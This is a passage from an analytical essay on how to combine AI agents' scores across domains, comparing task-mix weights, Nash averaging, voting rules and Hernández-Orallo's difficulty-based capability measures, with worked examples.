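Another option is to report a profile with no total, as ADeLe does. This avoids both the weights and the common scale, because each comparison stays within one domain, but it leaves many pairs of agents, including T and U, with no overall ranking. If two agents were equally likely to lead in each of ten domains, and the domains were independent, one of them would lead in all ten only about 0.2% of the time. Real abilities tend to rise together, so clear rankings are more common than that, but they are least likely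 between close competitors. Someone still has to choose the domains, and a single score for a broad domain can hide a weakness in part of it.

The weights can instead come from the mix of tasks in a particular use. Suppose a firm's tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and 70% of them are in X. T would complete 62% of the tasks and U 43%. If 70% were in Y instead, T would complete 38% and U 47%. These weights aren't arbitrary, because each firm can count its own tasks, but the results only show which agent would complete more of that firm's tasks, not which is more capable in general.

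If the firm can test the agents on a sample of its own work, it doesn't need a difficulty scale. The scale becomes useful when the work gets harder and the firm wants to predict how an agent will perform. Even then, the ranking can depend on the purpose of the evaluation. In his 2014 note on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo draws two curves with equal areas, one for an agent better at easy tasks and one for an agent better at hard tasks. He says that whether easy or hard tasks matter more depends on the evaluator's interests.

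### Nash averaging and voting

Weights can also come from the results. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which treats an evaluation as a game between two players. One player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its mix. Each agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly, so two copies of a task share the weight that one would have had.

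For the original agents A (90% and 30% in the two domains) and B (50% and 60%), Nash averaging gives the first domain a weight of three sevenths. The agents tie at exactly this weight, so both get a rating of 55.7%. If somebody splits the second domain, which reversed the ranking under the plain average, each half gets two sevenths and the ratings don't change. But because the ratings are tied, we can't use them to tell which agent is better.

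Adding a third agent can break the tie in either direction:

| Agents in the evaluation | Weight of the first domain | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 43% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| A, B and an agent that scores 100% and 40% | 29% | 47.1% | 57.1% |
| A, B and an agent that scores 20% and 95% | 48% | 58.9% | 55.2% |

A and B have the same scores in all three rows. Adding an agent that is very strong in the first domain shifts weight to the second, where B is better. Nash averaging therefore removes the dependence on duplicate tasks but makes the result depend on which agents take part. Lanctot and colleagues object to this sensitivity. They also object that the method needs comparable scores across tasks, and that it can ignore most tasks because it selects the ones that keep scores low.

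When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, a human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs of the time had not surpassed people, and that the collection contained too many games that suited programs. This is a reasonable warning about the choice of games, but the tie is weaker evidence that people and programs were equally good, because the method gives every agent in the equilibrium mix the same top rating. Balduzzi and colleagues also used a standard solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the most even one.

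The Atari analysis also needed a common scale, so Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. One agent with an enormous score on a game would leave all the others near 0, so this rule can also change how much a game matters. They acknowledge that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

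Lanctot and colleagues instead propose ranking the agents on each task and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Because only the order matters, tasks don't need a common scale, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

Voting doesn't remove the weights, and Lanctot and colleagues don't want it to. They reject immunity to duplicate tasks because evaluators would then have no way to give an important task more weight. The ranking also depends on the voting rule. In their pentathlon example, one agent beats each of its rivals in most events, and some rules put it first while others have it tie for first.

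*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, the voting method that Lanctot and colleagues favour, but extended from votes to scores of any size. Using scores keeps information about how large each win was, but it again requires a common scale.

### The strongest defence

The best argument for difficulty measures is that they leave the evaluator less to choose. Hernández-Orallo writes in the 2014 note that evaluators need only a distribution over the tasks at each difficulty, rather than one over all tasks. With a constant mix of domains, an agent's capability must lie between its lowest and highest domain abilities, which means between 4 and 5 for U and between 2 and 8 for T. An agent that reaches 6 in X and 7 in Y is ahead of U under every such mix, so evaluators can compare those two without settling the weights.

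The evaluator also has less freedom to favour a particular agent. In a domain sum, the evaluator can simply change the weight on coding from 10% to 20%. If difficulty is measured in human time, the evaluator would have to justify a different way of timing people, and others could check it by timing the same tasks. The evaluator still chooses the rule, but it applies to all domains at once, and the evaluator can set it before seeing any agent's results.

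Hernández-Orallo argues in his 2018 report that when difficulty is measured by solution complexity, the choice of machine matters less as agents become more capable. A 5-bit change in description length alters an environment's weight 32-fold in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it moves a task by only 5 bits on a difficulty scale, which matters little for an agent with an ability of 80.

This is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's weights, but the theory guarantees only that the change has some limit, which may be large. In C-test ONE, changing the language model more than doubled the difficulty of the puzzle about reversed month names. Hernández-Orallo accepts that two machines may give very different difficulty scales, and so different capabilities. He says this underlies many arguments about whether a test is biased for or against a group. To reduce the bias, he suggests using equipment that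 is new to everyone tested and problems with abstract, unfamiliar elements.

His 2018 report also addresses the problem of duplicate tasks. At each difficulty, the evaluator selects a solution at random, with every possible solution equally likely, and then picks a task which that solution solves. Ten tasks with the same simplest solution would share one solution's weight, much as copies of a task share a weight in Nash averaging. But the reference machine still determines which solutions belong at each difficulty, and two programs that differ only trivially may count as separate solutions. In the 2014 note, he had considered a similar scheme an extra complication, useful mainly for constructing a test.

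Hernández-Orallo anticipates the objection that any such mix is arbitrary because it doesn't match the tasks that people or animals encounter. He replies that people don't all face the same tasks, which is why many psychological tests use abstract puzzles. He adds that limiting a test to particular kinds of task makes it easier for AI systems to specialize in them.

This is a good answer to the objection that difficulty measures ignore some natural mix of tasks. But if no mix is natural, T's capability of 5 is no more correct than 3.5 or 6.5.
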